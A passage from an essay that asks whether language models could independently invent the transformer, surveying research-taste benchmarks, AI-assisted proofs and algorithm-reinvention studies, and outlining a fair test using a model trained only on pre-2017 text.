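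No such score exists for choosing between projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared the models' preferences with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of pairs, while other researchers would have agreed on an estimated 77 per cent. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) describes a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

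With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also rewards agreement with experts, which is a deeper problem because several experts doubted the transformer in 2017, and a model that shared their judgement perfectly might have rejected it.

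*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compared AI proposals with later research. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from a collection of papers that ended in 2025, and the benchmark compared these with papers from 2026. The models often chose the same tasks and general methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that the models were not simply seeing opportunities people had missed.

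### Why proofs are a different kind of success

These results contrast sharply with those in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A month earlier, OpenAI had posted solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) puts the number attempted at about 4,000.

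Language models can therefore find deep results that no person had found. But in each of these cases someone had already stated the problem. A proof is also either correct or incorrect, and a computer can often check it. OpenAI's model made progress on roughly one problem in eleven, which is an excellent result if people can easily pick out the successes.

Questions in other sciences can be just as well defined. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, cites a test in which GPT-6 Astra solved 98 per cent of 50 unpublished physics problems. The example question specifies the construction to use and the quantity to find.

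The transformer team had a measurable goal too, since anyone could compare BLEU scores and training compute. But the team could not tell from the goal which assumption was limiting translation quality. It could have been recurrence, the separate encoder and decoder, the vocabulary, or producing one word at a time. The team at first tried to drop word-by-word output as well, but failed.

The instruction "replace recurrence with self-attention" already makes the architectural choice for a language model, so most of the remaining work is engineering. A model that has to make that choice itself gets less reliable feedback than a mathematician does, because a good architecture can fail its first test if the learning rate is poor, while a correct proof passes its first check.

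The difference is one of degree, because a proof also requires deciding which approach to try. Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that Alpöge guided those decisions for much of the work.

### The answer is in the training data

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model with only pre-2017 knowledge would propose the transformer. Current models are unsuitable for such a test because their training data includes thousands of papers, tutorials and programs that explain the design. Some, like *You Could Have Invented Transformers*, explain how someone could have arrived at it. Telling a model to ignore everything after 2016 would not help, since it cannot reliably separate what it could have worked out from what it learned in training.

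The same problem affects reports of rediscovery. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent working to improve an image model found in two tests that a certain kind of attention worked better with one head than with several. It had not looked up the earlier paper that reported the same finding, but its underlying language model may well have learned from that paper in training. The agent therefore confirmed the finding, but we can't tell from the experiments where the idea came from.

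Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, came closest to a direct test. They trained three small open models to stop revealing what they knew about 20 classic algorithms, one at a time, and then set programming tasks that needed the missing algorithm. Beforehand, the two models trained to reason at length could solve almost all the tasks. Afterwards, there were nine algorithms that none of the three models recovered without hints, even with 128 attempts at each.

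One of those nine was Strassen's method, which multiplies two-by-two matrices using seven multiplications instead of the eight that seem necessary. The models did recover Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, in up to 88 per cent of attempts. With step-by-step hints, the two reasoning models recovered all 20 algorithms at least once.

These results are hard to apply to the transformer. The treatment probably left some knowledge behind, which would make the models look more inventive than they were. It may also have damaged related skills, which would make the models look less inventive, although their success with hints suggests that they could still program. The models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones might have done much better.

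### What a fair test would require

The cleanest solution is to train a new model on text written before the transformer became public. Zhao and colleagues rejected this approach for their own study because of the cost. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^23 operations:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^23

At 400 trillion operations per second, that is about 290,000 H100 GPU-hours, which a large AI company could supply but most universities could not. The model could itself be a transformer, since a network has no access to its own design.

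A cutoff of 31 May 2017 would include ConvS2S and exclude the transformer. Earlier cutoffs, such as the end of 2016 or September 2014, would show how much the later papers helped. A web page or paper from 2016 may contain later revisions, so the dates need care. *SciTBERT* (2026) dates each document by the latest time it could have been written, and trains a separate small model on scientific text for each year. However, those models only fill in missing words and could not write a research proposal.

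Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions and reason after the main training, often with examples written by newer models. Here the examples would also have to predate the cutoff, or come from mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes audits for leaked knowledge, which would also be needed here. The researchers could, for example, ask the model about events and terms from after the cutoff.

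The prompt must not reveal which assumption to drop. It could include the 2014 English–German data, the code for ConvS2S and for a recurrent translator, and a request for better translations with less training compute. If the model failed, a second prompt could add that recurrence leaves GPUs idle, and a third could add a hint to use attention within a sentence. The amount of help the model needed would be more informative than a pass or fail.

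The model would also need enough computing power to test its ideas. A reasonable budget is about 9 × 10^20 FLOPs, enough for the 276 full training runs of the base transformer that one eight-GPU machine could have completed before the 2017 deadline. A modern coding agent could write the programs, so that bad code wouldn't make a good idea look bad. But the agent's training data would include the transformer, so the agent might change a design to be more like it. TasteVal uses automatic monitors to check the messages between its researcher and its coder, and a similar check could block hints about the transformer.

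Scoring should cover both the ideas and the results. Judges who do not know which system wrote a proposal could give partial credit for removing recurrence from the encoder, removing it from the decoder, stacking self-attention layers, and adding information about word order. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) similarly scores agents by how many of an existing paper's findings they recover. BLEU and training compute would need separate scores, because a model might propose something like RNMT+ or dynamic convolutions, which matched the transformer's translation quality without being transformers.

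The model should get full credit only if it also chooses the right idea to test. If it wrote 1,000 proposals, one of which described the transformer, and tested 276 at random, it would have a 28 per cent chance of testing the right one. The researchers should repeat the experiment many times and include other inventions from the same period, since success or failure on a single famous design could be luck.

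The human baseline is the hardest part to arrange. A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* suggests comparing models with people who answered before the outcome was known, or with people from other fields who have not learned it. It is too late to collect answers from before the transformer was published in June 2017, and few capable programmers today have never heard of it. Physicists or engineers who know little about language models could take part after studying the same papers, but they would lack the experience of a translation researcher in 2017.

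Many researchers had access to the same literature between 2014 and 2017, but only one team is known to have built a translator entirely from self-attention. A model that proposed the transformer in only a few per cent of its runs might therefore still do as well as the people who worked on translation at the time.
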